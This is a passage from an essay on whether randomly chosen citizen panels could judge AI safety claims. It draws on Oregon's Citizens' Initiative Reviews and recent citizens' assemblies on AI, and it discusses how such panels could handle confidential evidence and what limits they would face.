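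Many voters never see the statements. In telephone surveys, 40 per cent of respondents had heard of the reviews in 2010 and 54 per cent had in 2014. About two-thirds of those who had heard of them in 2014 read the statements. Even these figures may be too high, because people who answer political surveys probably follow politics more closely than most. Only 9 per cent of the people contacted in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2012 took part in the surveys, according to slides titled *The Citizens’ Initiative Review*.

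The evidence on whether people trust the panels is mixed. In a 2014 online survey, 48 per cent of Oregon voters rated the panels' judgement as good or very good. The same share gave criminal juries that rating, compared with 36 per cent for the state legislature and 19 per cent for Congress. But *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) found that voters in three states were on average unsure about such panels or inclined to distrust them. Explaining how the panels worked did not increase trust. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both campaigns, which would be a problem for a science court.

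### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, convened a citizens' assembly on AI. Starting from 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, it brought together 40 people, who made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control (EPFL AI Center, 2025, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). The centre also surveyed 734 residents. It describes itself as a source of independent knowledge, but because it does AI research, it has some interest in how the public sees the technology.

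In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked randomly chosen residents how its government should use AI. They met over three weekends and considered bias, accuracy, the environmental effects of data centres and possible improvements to county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40 members, while Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports 29.

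Apparently no member of either assembly saw a frontier developer's confidential evidence. They didn't need to, because they were asked to propose rules and principles, not to decide whether a particular model was safe. The assemblies show that ordinary people will spend several days discussing AI and can agree on recommendations, but neither assembly tested whether a panel could assess a safety claim.

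Some people want panels to take on larger questions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore called for a worldwide assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance (Landemore, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent UK assembly.

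### What could a panel judge?

A panel could help most with deciding how much risk is acceptable, because technical experts have no special authority on that question and many people have not formed a view. MacKenzie and Warren suggest that when people have not yet formed a view, panels can also work out what the public is likely to care about once it starts paying attention. The government could then set limits on risk with some idea of what informed citizens would accept.

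A small panel might give a misleading answer, however. Suppose the public is evenly divided about a risk, and members vote as they would have before they met. A panel of 24 would have about a 15 per cent chance of splitting at least two to one, just because of who was picked. With 160 members, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Observers rated Oregon's panels highly overall but thought they had not examined the values behind each proposal well enough.

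Panel members could also judge whether a company had answered a question. A company can take weeks to write a careful reply to a published criticism, but a manager in front of a panel has to answer at once. Members could ask why Anthropic's trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and keep asking if the answer was vague. A well-coached witness might still convince them with a fluent but wrong answer, so they would need an expert critic in the room to point out the error.

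The panel's judgment would depend heavily on who chose its witnesses. If all 24 members heard the same slanted testimony, their agreement would be little better evidence than one member's opinion. Even well-meaning organisers can weaken a panel. In 2014 Oregon saved money by shortening its reviews and dropping the neutral witnesses, so members heard only from the two campaigns. If a developer paid for a panel and picked the experts, choosing members by lottery would make the process look fairer than it was.

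The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection to letting panels stand in for the public. By the end of the process, the members have learned things other people have not and may have changed their minds, so they are no longer typical citizens. People who simply accept the panel's conclusion are deferring to it blindly, much as they might defer to an expert. This objection is much stronger when the panel's reasons are secret than when they are published, because people can read published reasons and disagree with them.

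### Can citizens judge secret evidence?

Ballange (2024) argues that people should trust a panel only if its deliberations have been open to the public throughout and its members can reasonably justify the result to other citizens. A panel that examined a developer's confidential evidence would fail the first condition. It might also fail the second, because confidentiality could prevent members from explaining why they had voted to approve a model.

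Juries sometimes work under similar restrictions. In a trial about trade secrets, a judge can close the courtroom for part of the evidence and order the jurors not to reveal it. Criminal juries usually give no reasons, yet many people respect their verdicts. But jurors work within strict rules. A judge with no stake in the case decides what stays secret, lawyers for both sides can attack the evidence, and a convicted defendant can appeal.

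A panel on AI safety could borrow some of these rules. An independent official, not the developer, would decide what to keep secret. An outside specialist with full access would argue against the developer. Panel members who leaked evidence would face penalties. The panel would publish its vote, the reasons it could disclose and whether the secret evidence had changed the result.

Some evidence, such as detailed plans for a biological weapon, would still be too dangerous to show the panel. Admitting only people with security clearance would defeat the purpose of choosing members by lot. Members would therefore have to rely on a specialist's summary of such evidence, as the public already does.

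Time is another limit. A five-day review could fit into the ten weeks that Mythos 5.1 lasted, but an assembly like British Columbia's would still have been meeting long after the model was gone. It would make more sense for a large assembly to spend months deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and for auditors to test each new model against that level. If the developer and the auditors disagreed, a small panel could question both in public.

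A panel of people who do not work in the field would add to an audit a considered judgement about whether the remaining risk is worth taking, which more testing cannot provide. It could also press a company to answer its critics. It could not find a fault that the auditors had missed, such as a filter that was switched off, and it could not force a developer to hand over evidence or delay a release unless the law gave it that power.
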